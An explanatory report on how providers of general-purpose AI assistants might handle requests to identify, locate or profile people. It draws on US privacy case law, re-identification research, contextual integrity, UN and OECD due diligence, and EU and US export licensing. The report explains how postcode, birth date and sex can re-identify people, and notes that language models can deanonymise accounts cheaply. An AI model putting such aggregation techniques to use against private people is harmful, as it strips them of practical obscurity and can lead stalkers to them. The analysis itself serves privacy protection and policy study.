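# How a general-purpose AI assistant should handle requests to identify, locate or profile people

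## What people ask for, and why public facts can still do harm

A general-purpose assistant is an AI model that a company offers to the public for any task, unlike a tool built for one use, such as a face-search engine for police forces. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Because the leading assistants can read photographs and search the web, people ask them who someone is, where they live or what they believe. Many of these questions are ordinary and some are dangerous, but the provider (the company that runs the assistant) usually sees only the text of the conversation.

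Two older sets of rules cover products that can be used for good or harm. Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm to people's rights linked to its business. Dual-use export licensing controls the export of products with both civil and harmful or military uses. Both give weight to who will use a product and for what. They don't fit a chat assistant open to everyone well, because its provider rarely knows who is using it or why.

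### Three requests

A picture editor captioning a photograph of a summit may ask "Who is this?", and so may a man who photographed a stranger on a train. Both are asking for identification, which means attaching a name to a face, an account, a text or a description. Where someone has removed or withheld the name, as with an anonymous account or a hospital record, finding the real person is called re-identification or deanonymisation.

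A clerk who has to deliver court papers routinely asks where someone is, and a violent former partner may ask the same question. Tracking means finding out where someone lives or is, whether once or repeatedly. Home addresses, the subject of a December 2025 test of xAI's chatbot Grok, are the clearest case, because a correct answer can lead the asker to the person's door.

"What is this person's religion?" has legitimate uses, though it sounds worse than the other two questions. A researcher studying whether a lender turns down Muslim applicants more often may have only the applicants' names, and must guess their religion from those. An official compiling a list of a religious minority needs the same guesses. Demographic inference means guessing a trait such as race, religion, age or sexual orientation from other data. A wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one, because people on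 such a list suffer for what its maker believes about them.

An assistant can seldom tell the editor from the man on the train by the wording of a request, but it is often easier to establish whom the request is about. A private person holds no public role that bears on the request. A public figure is prominent in some field, like an actor or the head of a large company. A public official acting in office is someone using the power of the state, as a minister does when signing an order. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a dissent by Judge Starr, an appeals judge, who thought the public might have a significant interest in the criminal record of a public figure or a holder of high office, and contrasted them with the "otherwise inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor". These categories depend more on the capacity in which someone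 acts than on who they are, so a senator's public role makes their votes a public matter but not their children's school run. A junior police officer is harder to place because they have no prominence but a great deal of power during an arrest.

### Practical obscurity

The best-known argument about harmless public facts also comes from that 1989 case. The FBI kept "rap sheets", histories of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested the sheets of four members of one family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. The FBI released three of the sheets after those men had died and withheld the fourth. The correspondent and the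 group wanted only what was already on the public record somewhere, and they argued that the surviving man's privacy interest in that information was close to nil.

All nine justices sided with the government. They reasoned that someone willing to search courthouse files, county archives and police stations across the country might piece the history together, but that releasing a single computerised summary is very different. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that if the summary had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Act to get it. The surviving man stood to lose his practical obscurity, the protection people have because facts about them, though public, are hard to find and combine. This protection grows with time. The justices recalled an earlier case about disciplinary summaries at the Air Force Academy, which had been posted on 40 bulletin boards, mostly with the names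 blacked out. The Court had recognised a privacy interest there too, because a cadet's colleagues might since have forgotten the affair.

The ruling interprets only one exemption in one statute, and the opinion separates that question from whether a person could sue for invasion of privacy or claim a constitutional right. The test was whether the record would shed light on the conduct of government. The requester's identity and purpose did not matter, so a reporter investigating corruption had no stronger claim than a curious stranger. This is harsh on reporters, but it suits a system that would give the same record to the next person who asks, such as an assistant that cannot check who is typing. The Department of Justice had already told the reporters whether it held any record of financial crime, the question with the clearest public interest, and refused the rest. An assistant can also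 give a partial answer of that kind.

Public information can stay obscure because it takes effort to find and piece together, but that protection ends when the work becomes easy. Hartzog and Selinger (2013) argued in *Big Data in Small Hands* that supposedly public disclosures were not nearly as public as courts had claimed, and warned that this would change once tools for analysing large amounts of data became easy to use. Language models now match pseudonymous accounts to real people so cheaply that practical obscurity no longer protects the accounts' owners, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

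### Aggregation: the postcode example

Easy searching matters more because facts that are harmless on their own can be combined into a profile that is harmful. This is called aggregation, and the standard demonstration of it uses three facts that people give out all the time.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex (Sweeney 2000, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*). Hospital data that many states passed on to researchers and companies had no names, but it often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could match them on those three fields and learn a named person's diagnosis. Sweeney's early example was a former governor of Massachusetts, according to *How unique am I?* on the project site AboutMyInfo.

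Such a match would usually point to only one person. In a postcode with 8,000 residents, close to the American average in the 1990 census, 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 possible combinations. That is about seven combinations for every resident, so most residents will have one that nobody else there shares. Working from census counts by age band, Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex probably single out 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million.

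The figure became famous, and it is too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If *n* people of the same sex and birth year live in one postcode, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is then

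(364/365)^(*n* − 1).

The postcode of 8,000 has 160 groups of people with the same sex and birth year. Each group has 50 people, for which the formula gives 87%. But the average person lives in a postcode larger than the average postcode. In Golle's data, the typical American under fifty belongs to a group of about 200, for which the formula gives only 58%.

Golle was not certain what caused the gap but suspected the way the 1990 census tabulated ages. Sweeney's counting rule is a likelier cause. It treats everyone in an age band as probably unique whenever the band has no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. But people can share a combination even when there are enough for everyone to have a different one, just as two pupils in a class of thirty will probably share a birthday. There are 7,300 combinations for ages 25 to 34, so if a postcode had 7,000 residents of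 those ages, the rule would count them all as unique. By Golle's formula, fewer than four in ten would be.

To find someone whose three facts are unique, the finder still needs a list that links those facts to names and includes that person. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a test on volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. About 579 of them had given all three facts. Sweeney named 241 of these, or 42%, and nearly all the names were correct.

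A full birth date, sex and postcode are therefore unique to roughly six in ten people, and in that one test they led to an actual name for four in ten, which is still a lot to get from three facts. Golle found that the share of unique people drops from 63% to about 4% when the full birth date is replaced with the month and year, and to 0.2% with the year alone. An assistant that gives a person's age and region has therefore disclosed far less than one that gives a birth date and postcode, though most people wouldn't call anything in either answer a secret. How much harm the next fact does depends on what the asker already has, and the provider may see only part of that.

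### Contextual integrity and its rival

Sweeney's arithmetic shows that combining facts matters, but it doesn't settle when doing so is wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has worked on that question since the 1990s. Her *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) begins with Lotus Marketplace: Households, a planned CD-ROM of names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits for some 120 million Americans. About 30,000 people wrote in to protest, and in January 1991 the two companies behind the product cancelled it. Their executives still insisted that it would have violated nobody's privacy. Critics had little to answer with, because the theories of the day protected intimate matters and private places, which made a violation of privacy in public close to a contradiction in terms.

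Nissenbaum's answer is contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care or education, and violates privacy when it breaches them. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow by five things: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes. Even very personal information can pass without loss of privacy if the flow fits the norms, as when tenants show landlords their finances. Voters likewise expect to know how their representatives vote. If any of the five changes, the flow has to be judged again. Court records have the same subjects and contents online as on paper in a courthouse, but different people read them, on different terms. The postman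 and the neighbours know a person's home address without harm to anyone, but the same address could do harm if the recipient is someone that person moved to get away from.

The theory also helps with guesses about religion. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of raw data also cover what someone infers from it. A staff page lists an employee's name so that customers can reach the right person. A guess at the employee's faith from that name is a different type of information, which the page doesn't include.

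A simpler, opposing view is that anyone may use what is public. American law has mostly favored this view. *Reporters Committee* itself cites an earlier ruling that the Constitution bars a state from punishing someone for publishing a dead rape victim's name obtained from public records. The law article *The Case for Online Obscurity* criticizes courts and lawmakers for generally treating online information as public if any hypothetical person could find it. The view's merits are that people can tell in advance what it permits, and reporters don't have to justify their curiosity to an official or a company. It also supports a practical objection to refusing requests, which is that the record remains available and the person refused may simply be the one who can't afford a private investigator.

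The objection about refusals still has force when the fact is one search away, but much less when the assistant would be collecting scattered facts. Someone could in principle collect a hundred such facts without help but may never do so, and an assistant that does it in a minute makes the collecting more likely.

Contextual integrity often fails to give a definite answer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes applying it to a new technology by finding an older setting that resembles the new one and borrowing its norms. A flow of information that departs from those norms is suspect, but may still be acceptable if it serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. Each step leaves room to argue. An assistant might resemble a reference librarian, a private detective or a well-informed friend, and the norms differ for each. Diamantis expects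 that in court this freedom would favour companies, which can pay for the better argument. A provider writing its own rules has even more freedom, since it both picks the analogy and judges the result. The five-part description is a good way to notice what a request would change, but it isn't enough on its own to decide the request.

### Where a provider can draw a line

The law leaves much of that decision to providers. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, King and Saade (2026) call on policymakers to consider constraints on what models output. They note that without firm rules, the public depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily. A provider can act at four points.

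A provider's most immediate safeguard is control over the model's answer. Through training or instructions, the provider can have the model refuse, answer in part, or answer less precisely, such as by giving a city instead of a street. This safeguard acts before any harm occurs, but it is poorly suited to preventing aggregation, because a patient user can collect details about a person across separate conversations, none of them alarming on its own.

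Terms of use forbid stalking, doxxing (revealing someone's address or other identifying details against their will) and other listed conduct. They place no burden on honest users. A determined stalker will ignore them, but they give the provider grounds for closing an account.

Control over access means offering a capability, such as matching faces to names, only to customers the provider has approved. Only this approach lets a provider check identity and purpose before answering; in an open chat, it can't verify a claim like "I am a journalist." Approval takes time and paperwork, and it tends to shut out people with no institution behind them, including freelance reporters.

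Monitoring afterwards means reviewing use for patterns, such as one account asking about the same private person day after day. It can catch users who assemble a profile from many separate answers, which rules applied to one answer at a time miss. But by then the user already has the answers, and the provider has to examine its users' conversations, including a reporter's notes on a confidential source.

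## Human rights due diligence: the 2020 US guidance for sellers of surveillance tools

Sellers of surveillance equipment faced this problem before AI providers did. Police can use a phone-tracking system to find a kidnapped child or a dissident, and the company that made it is seldom present when they do. The main international standard for such a company's responsibilities to the people its products are used on is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The Principles create no new legal obligations. They apply to businesses of every size and sector, and a company can't excuse its conduct by saying that local law allowed it.

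A business should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. It needs a public policy, a way to repair harm it has done, and due diligence. Due diligence means assessing the actual and possible effects of the business on people, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked, and telling outsiders about it. The company should start as early as it can and repeat the process before big decisions such as a product launch. It has to look for harm to other people, not just the risks of lawsuits and bad publicity that most large companies already track. It also has to ask those people, or someone who can speak for them, what they are worried about.

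### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and help repair the damage. If it contributes, it should end its contribution, help repair its share of the damage, and use its leverage (its power to change what the wrongdoer does) to reduce any harm that remains. If it is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship but hasn't contributed to it, it has no duty to repair the damage but should still use its leverage. If it has no leverage and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, after first asking whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

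A seller's responsibility depends largely on whether it contributed to a harm or was only linked to it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates the difference with two examples in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. In the first, a company sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages and flags signs of fatigue or hostility to the employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for union-busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. In the second example, a university gets access to the same software for a productivity study and secretly uses it on its own staff. The seller has not substantially facilitated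 this harm, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and there were no signs that the university was a risk.

The two stories involve the same software but differ in what the seller could have known about the user and the purpose. The provider of an open chat assistant mostly lacks that information.

### The eight steps

On 30 September 2020, after two years of work, the US State Department published guidance that turns the Principles into a checklist for American companies. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), it covers any product that someone can use, with or without the maker's permission, to collect or monitor sensitive or identifying information about people. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, notes that this includes unintended surveillance capabilities.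 An assistant that reads photographs and searches the web would fit the description. But the guidance applies only when the customer is a foreign government or a private body close to one. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary users, though a provider can still apply its questions to them.

The seller first checks whether the product's main purpose, or one of its built-in capabilities, is to collect sensitive data about identifiable people or draw sensitive conclusions about them. It then considers whether a buyer could use the product that way without modifying it, and whether the buyer could get the same capability elsewhere. Reports that others have misused a similar product are a "red flag", the guidance's term for a warning sign that calls for a closer look.

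The seller should then review the record of the particular agency as well as the country, using the State Department's annual human rights reports, the press and local organisations. It should find out whether the agency has targeted journalists or minorities and how closely it is tied to the security services. Red flags include past misuse of similar products, armed conflict in the region and the continuing detention of journalists or activists.

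The seller then reviews the laws of the buyer's country, perhaps with a lawyer's help, because even police with a good record can become dangerous when no judge can stop them. Red flags include vague or secret surveillance laws, courts that lack independence, rules that force companies to store data inside the country, and heavy state control of the telephone and internet networks.

In the fourth step, the seller looks at everyone else in the deal, such as distributors, resellers and contractors. The seller asks how they intend to use the product and whether it might end up with someone else. One red flag is that the stated end-user is probably not the only one.

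The seller weighs the red flags together, so one alone does not rule out a sale. It asks whether it can reduce the risk and, if it can't, whether it should sell at all. The fifth step is to change the product for countries with poor human rights records by removing capabilities, restricting later upgrades, collecting less data, or adding a way for people to report misuse.

The sixth step covers safeguards before the sale. The contract should name the forbidden uses and let the seller cut the buyer off if it finds evidence of misuse. Where feasible, the seller should keep control of the product, for example by offering access over the internet instead of installing it on the buyer's machines, or by issuing licence keys that expire. If the seller can't know the final use, it should at least put human rights terms in the user agreement.

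The seventh step applies after the sale. The seller should investigate every complaint and, if one is credible and serious, limit support or disable the product remotely until the investigation ends. It should also repeat its checks before renewing a licence or when politics in the buyer's country change. In the last step, the seller should report publicly, at least once a year, on its due diligence and on credible complaints.

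The guidance is voluntary and does not change export law. Some in the industry doubted from the start that companies could follow it. *Comments US State Department Draft Guidance Export Surveillance Technology* (2019), a response to an earlier draft by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that many firms lack the means to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to abuse a product. It also objected that "surveillance" describes how people use a product more than the product itself. That objection applies even more strongly to a general-purpose assistant.

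As of 2026, it is unclear whether the present administration supports the guidance. BIS (2023), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, directed exporters to it, and BIS's *Human Rights* web page, marked 2024, still listed it. Because the guidance was never binding, the uncertainty matters little to a provider that borrows its questions, though the provider can't cite them as current US policy.

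### Severity and likelihood

A company can rarely address every risk at once, so under Principle 24 of the UN text it should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how fully they can be restored to their previous situation. An OECD example of grave harm, close to the subject of this report, is the use of an AI system to track a target group's movements and daily habits in order to act against them.

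An ordinary business multiplies the cost of an accident by its probability, and accepts a rare disaster if frequent small gains outweigh it. That is reasonable when the same company takes the gains and the losses, but a person whose stalker has found their new flat gets nothing from the thousands of happy reunions that the same service arranged. The Principles rely on repair once prevention has failed, and the worst harms, such as death, cannot be repaired. A seller's estimate of likelihood also deserves some suspicion, because likelihood is hard to measure and the seller has a reason to guess low.

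The OECD doesn't go as far. It judges the importance of a risk by both severity and likelihood. A company that faces a rare but grave risk and a common but mild one should watch both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

Each approach goes wrong for an assistant if its provider applies it mechanically to one request at a time. Almost any question about a person could lead to terrible harm, so an assistant that considered only severity would refuse to say where a footballer trains. If it considered only likelihood, it would answer nearly everything, because nearly everyone who asks is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets a million requests a month for private people's home addresses, and that one in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm. Each request has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, but an assistant that answered them all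 would give an address to someone who means harm about 100 times a month.

The provider should therefore estimate the likelihood of harm for each kind of request as a whole, and first examine the kinds that could cause the most severe harm. It must also consider how much an answer would help an attacker. Fans usually know where a footballer trains, so naming the training ground helps an attacker little, but a home address may be the only information the attacker lacks.

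### From a sale to a single request

Most of the seller's questions have a counterpart in a chat, though some lose a good deal on the way.

| What a seller asks | What to ask about a single request |
|---|---|
| Can a buyer use the product to collect or analyse identifying data? | What could the user do with this answer that they can't do now? |
| Have others misused similar products? | Do people often misuse answers of this kind? |
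| What is the buyer's record? | What has the user revealed about their relationship to the person? |
| Do laws and courts restrain the buyer? | Could this fact bring the person violence or punishment where they live, and could they get protection? |
| Who else may end up with the product? | Who else may see the answer or act on it? |
| Can the seller remove a capability? | Would a vaguer answer, or another route, serve the user's purpose? |
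| Would ending the relationship harm anyone's rights? | Who loses if the assistant refuses, and how much? |

The buyer's record is the hardest part of the guidance for an AI assistant to check. A seller can read years of press coverage about a ministry and telephone an embassy to ask about it, while an assistant has only a few lines of text that the user wrote.

### The former schoolmate

Suppose a user writes that they were at school with someone thirty years ago. They give the person's full name, the school and the town, and ask where the person lives now. They don't say why they want to know, and the assistant can search the web.

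With an address, the user could show up at the schoolmate's home. To find the address, the assistant would combine the name, school and town with any other details it came across, which would end the schoolmate's practical obscurity. It may also pick the wrong person and send the user to a stranger's home.

People who want to hurt a former partner or an old enemy often need this fact, so the red flag about the product is always present. But the user has written nothing alarming. A remark that the schoolmate had cut off contact, changed their name or must not find out about the search would count heavily against answering, as would earlier questions about the same person's workplace or daily routine. The absence of such remarks counts for much less, because a user with bad intentions can leave them out and just as easily invent a friendly reason. In an open chat, the assistant should therefore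 give signs of hostility more weight than reassurances.

The schoolmate appears to be a private person. The law where they live also matters, because it gives some protection to someone with a court order against a violent relative but none to someone hiding from the authorities. Nothing in the request shows whether the schoolmate is in either situation.

At worst, the harm is of the gravest kind. It would affect few people, probably the schoolmate and their household. It is also very hard to undo, because nobody can make the user forget an address and the schoolmate's only real remedy is to move. Naming only a city would carry far less risk.

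The provider is involved in two ways. First, it discloses the address itself. In the OECD's closest scenario, a company trains a generative model on scraped data and its users' private data, and fails to stop the model from revealing private information in its answers. The OECD concludes that this company is causing the harm to privacy. The case is weaker when the address comes from a public directory, and anyone who holds that public facts are free for all to use would see no harm in disclosing it.

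If the user then goes to the house and attacks the schoolmate, the user causes that harm, but the provider may have contributed to it. Comparison with the university in the OECD's example suggests that it did not, because nothing about this user made an attack foreseeable, while comparison with the monitoring company, which lacked safeguards, suggests that it did. The better reading is that a provider contributes if it gives private addresses to anyone who asks, since it knows that some of them will use the addresses to harm people. If it has a reasonable safeguard and the user gets round it by lying, the provider is at most directly linked to the harm.

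Almost all of the provider's control comes before the assistant answers. The seller of a tracking system can withhold updates or switch the system off, but if a provider closes a user's account, the user still has the address. The safeguards that the State Department recommends for use after a sale therefore do little when the assistant has disclosed a single fact, and the provider has to rely on safeguards applied before the answer.

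One of the guidance's suggestions, tailoring the product, works well when a user asks for an old schoolmate's address. Most people who ask about an old schoolmate want to get in touch, which doesn't require an address. The assistant can withhold it and suggest that a mutual friend or the school's alumni office pass on a message, which leaves the schoolmate free to reply or not. Honest users lose some time and may never hear back, although silence may be what the schoolmate wants. Someone who has to deliver court papers loses more, because a message won't do and they may have to pay a professional. If the user adds that the schoolmate has blocked them everywhere, the assistant shouldn't help with a message either.

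The provider can reach this result without finding out who the user is. The result depends on how severe the harm could be and how easy the alternative is, and either might change with a different question.

### A few buyers or millions of users

The schoolmate example took several paragraphs to work through, but an assistant may have a second or two to assess a request. The UN Principles address a milder form of this problem. Under them, a company with too many business relationships to examine one by one should find the general areas where the risk is greatest and start there. The OECD calls this approach essential for general-purpose AI, where a company may have links to harm through "hundreds or thousands" of business relationships. That is still far fewer than the millions of strangers who use an assistant, and the "users" to whom the OECD addresses part of its guidance are companies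 that use AI in their work. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by the sustainable-business consultancy BSR, is closer to the chat assistant's situation because it treats individual users as a separate part of the chain, alongside model developers and the companies that deploy the models.

In practice, the provider has to do the long analysis once for each kind of request and train the model to apply the result. Similarly, the OECD suggests that companies with many sales set criteria to flag the risky ones, examine those more closely before approving them, and let the rest through. An assistant could answer most questions about people in the ordinary way and reserve caution for a short list of requests, including those for private home addresses. An assistant that follows such a list will handle some cases wrongly. The provider should revisit the list whenever the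 product changes, such as when the assistant gains web search or memory of past conversations.

The State Department wanted sellers to keep control of their products where they could. An assistant that runs on the provider's computers fits this guidance better than most surveillance equipment does, because it stays under the provider's control by default. A company that publishes its model for others to download gives up that control.

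Complaints are a bigger problem, because many of the safeguards assume that someone will notice misuse and report it. A schoolmate with an unexpected visitor will probably never learn that an assistant supplied the address. The provider can't consult the people affected beforehand either, because it doesn't know who they will be. The Principles allow a company to consult independent experts instead, and organisations that help victims of stalking and domestic violence are an obvious choice. The provider can also test its assistant by asking it about invented people or volunteers. It would have to do both before any complaint arrives, which is not how the guidance expects a seller to learn of misuse.

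### UN and OECD work on AI, and its critics

The US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) acknowledges that due diligence applies to AI but that guidance on how to do it was underdeveloped. Much of the later guidance still did not cover companies that run AI assistants. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) deals with governments and businesses that buy or deploy AI without developing it, and mostly with "narrow" systems built for one task. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's notice *United Nations*, a separate report by the UN human rights office to the same session of the Human Rights Council explores how companies that design and develop AI can apply the Principles.

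In June 2026 the office returned to the subject with a report centred on due diligence. According to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report warns that AI systems process data on a scale that produces group-based, systemic and cumulative harms. Such harms are another reason to assess whole categories of requests. In July the UN's B-Tech Project, which applies the Principles to digital technology, discussed a toolkit for bringing human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), by Research ICT Africa, a policy institute that took part, objects that rights are usually considered only after a system is in use, the harm has surfaced and the courts are involved.

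The OECD's guidance, published in February 2026, is the most practical of these texts, and it drew criticism at once. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, called it a useful resource in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* but faulted it for failing to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. Linis-Dinco (2026), in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for a foundation that works with activists in Southeast Asia, rejected the approach itself, arguing that it treats the harms of AI as business risks for companies to manage.

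It is hard to tell whether companies that follow the guidance behave any differently, but its text gives reason to doubt that it would force much change. The guidance is voluntary, describes due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection, and lets each company respond first to the risk that "the enterprise considers most significant at that time". In the schoolmate case, a provider could note that the address is public, that most users are harmless and that a rival would supply it anyway, and decide to answer. It could then defend that decision as the product of due diligence, and nobody would have the power to overrule it.

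Partly for this reason, governments have begun to make some of these duties binding. The UN Working Group describes this shift from voluntary guidelines to law and cites the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain systems and requires some of those who deploy AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The group also found gaps, including that European companies may still export systems that the Act bans at home. *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, reports that the UN human rights office wants to go further, with regulation and mandatory due diligence for AI developers and data brokers, the companies that collect and sell records about people. Export licensing already takes the final decision away from the seller, because an official can refuse the sale.

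## Dual-use licensing: how the EU and the US judge a sale

An export licence is a government's permission to send a product to a buyer abroad. Suppose a European company wants to sell a foreign police force software that searches stored camera footage for a face. The licensing officer has to establish what the software can do, because a product on the government's control list needs a licence even if the buyer's use is legitimate. The officer also considers the end-user, who will finally hold the product, and the end-use, what they will do with it, because a missing-persons unit and a political police department may belong to the same ministry and want the same software.

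The destination matters because the buyer's government may have a record of abuse, and because the buyer may pass the software to someone else, which officials call diversion. What the seller knew also matters, since a seller that ignored obvious warnings may face a penalty. The officer may also attach conditions. For example, under US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, a company that sends certain spacecraft to an allied country for launch may need the Defense Department's approval for a plan to protect the technology, and may have to let the department monitor the launch.

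### What the EU counts as a surveillance product

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items, including software. It defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use products "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The EU's control list names some of these products, such as devices that intercept mobile phone traffic, tools for operating spyware, and systems that map who communicates with whom across a national internet backbone.

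The definition leaves a lot to interpret, and the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain it phrase by phrase. The European Commission, the EU's executive, released them in October 2024 as a recommendation, which is not binding in EU law. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they mainly address when an exporter should alert the authorities.

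"Specially designed" means that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when people can't objectively expect it, and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Even a visible camera can contribute to covert surveillance if its operator uses the footage for a purpose passers-by weren't told about. A product needs only one of the listed capabilities, so software that analyses data but collects none can qualify.

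Face recognition does not qualify automatically, because it has many other uses, such as verifying someone's identity. It may qualify if it can monitor or analyse stored video images, but the exporter must still examine whether its main purpose was covert surveillance. The Council describes how police track the location of suspects and how companies track employees or shoppers, and notes that smartphones and cars now serve as tracking devices. It gives no test for telling a controlled tracker from an ordinary one.

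Ordinary video cameras are outside the definition because they don't take data from an information system. The German licensing authority took a similar view of cameras and microphones, even those that can also record covertly, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2021). But the Council adds that a system combining cameras with AI may qualify as a whole.

### The catch-all clause

Surveillance products change faster than governments can update a list, so a catch-all clause requires a licence for an unlisted product when someone knows or suspects that its end-use is harmful. Article 5 of the Regulation is the catch-all clause for cyber-surveillance items, and the harms it covers are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law.

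If the national authority tells an exporter that its product is or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter learns of the intended use through its own due diligence, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also pass a law that requires a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspicion. A state that imposes a licence requirement tells the other member states, which have 30 working days to review the information.

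A violation can count as serious without being widespread if its consequences for the people affected are severe. The Council of the European Union notes that surveillance of journalists, activists and others can lead to arbitrary detention, torture or killing. Its red flags are similar to those in the State Department's guidance and include marketing that mentions covert surveillance. Exporters should also review end-use statements, in which buyers declare how they will use the product.

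Article 5's standard of knowledge is the hardest part of it to apply to an assistant. Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" of a misuse only if it has positive knowledge that the buyer intends it. A theoretical risk isn't enough, but the exporter must take steps to find out what the buyer intends.

The US has punished a seller that should have known who its customer was. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes how Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design technology to a Chinese military university that was using another name. The university was on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign buyers, and BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" the customer's true identity. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

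In the earlier invented example, one request in 10,000 for a private home address comes from someone who means harm. The provider knows roughly how many such users there are but has no positive knowledge about any one of them, so it would have nothing to report under the European standard. Under due diligence, knowledge about the whole group is reason enough to change how the assistant handles such requests. Due diligence is the better guide here, because a provider that waited for positive knowledge would in effect be waiting for users to admit they mean harm.

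A few users state a harmful purpose, or come close to it, and the catch-all clause is a good model for handling their requests. If a user writes that a woman has moved to get away from him and then asks which gym is nearest to her office, the assistant has the kind of knowledge that Article 5 requires. The gym question would be harmless on its own, but the assistant has to judge it in light of what he wrote before.

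### Why an assistant mostly falls outside the definition

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks for her name and the neighbourhood she lives in. If the assistant searches the web and answers, it has collected and analysed data about her without her knowledge. This fits much of the definition, because the search is covert and the web is an information system. A police force might buy a purpose-built tool to do the same work.

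The assistant still falls outside the definition of a cyber-surveillance item because its developers built it for letters, homework, programming and many other tasks, not mainly for covert surveillance. Article 5's catch-all clause applies only to cyber-surveillance items, so it doesn't cover the assistant either. Article 4 has a catch-all clause for dual-use items in general, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

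The Council of the European Union makes a similar distinction in its notes on one of the listed products, systems for surveillance of internet traffic. That control does not apply to social networks or commercial search engines, which process data that users give them. The exclusion applies only to that entry on the list, but an assistant with web search is much more like a search engine than a tap on a national network.

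The law also applies only when something leaves the EU. If a man in Lyon asks an assistant about his neighbour, there is no export, however dangerous the answer. The EU treats making software available online to someone outside the EU as an export, but people using a chat service receive answers, not the software itself, so this rule probably does not cover an ordinary conversation.

The Regulation's rules on "technical assistance" do not require a licence for help with finding a dissident. They define the term to include instruction and advice by electronic means, which fairly describes much of what a chatbot does, but the licence requirement covers only assistance that relates to listed products and is intended for the weapons and military uses in Article 4.

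A company that builds a product on an assistant could be in a different position. If it connects the model to camera archives and sells the result to security services for finding protesters, covert surveillance may well be the product's main purpose. The provider's model would then be one component of a system that needs a licence. Under the guidelines, exporters should consider whether their product could become part of such a system, and a provider that sells businesses access to its model can do the same.

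The "specially designed" test makes sense for a licensing office, which would otherwise have to license every laptop and search engine. It helps little when a provider is deciding which questions its assistant should answer, because two products that give the same answer can do the same harm, whatever their designers intended. The provider should consider the task instead. A request to find every online photograph of a named private person and work out where each was taken is a request for surveillance, even if the user's previous request was harmless.

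### American crime-control licences

The United States requires licences for a range of police equipment to promote human rights abroad. The products include fingerprint analysers, lie detectors, police infrared viewers, some shotguns and related software. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case and generally looks favourably on them, unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that someone will use the product to violate or abuse human rights.

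In October 2020, BIS extended this test to most other products that need a licence for a different reason, if the end-user could use them specifically to abuse human rights. *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that reviewers may now also consider abuses by private individuals and organisations, as well as by the importing country's government. This second change makes the test more relevant to an AI assistant, because a stalker who asks it to find someone is a private individual.

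The American test is based on risk and doesn't require proof of the buyer's intent. Article 5, the European clause, determines whether an unlisted product needs a licence, while the American test helps decide whether an applicant gets one, so the two are not exactly comparable. Applied to an assistant, the American test supports the same approach as due diligence, which is to reserve caution for a short list of requests.

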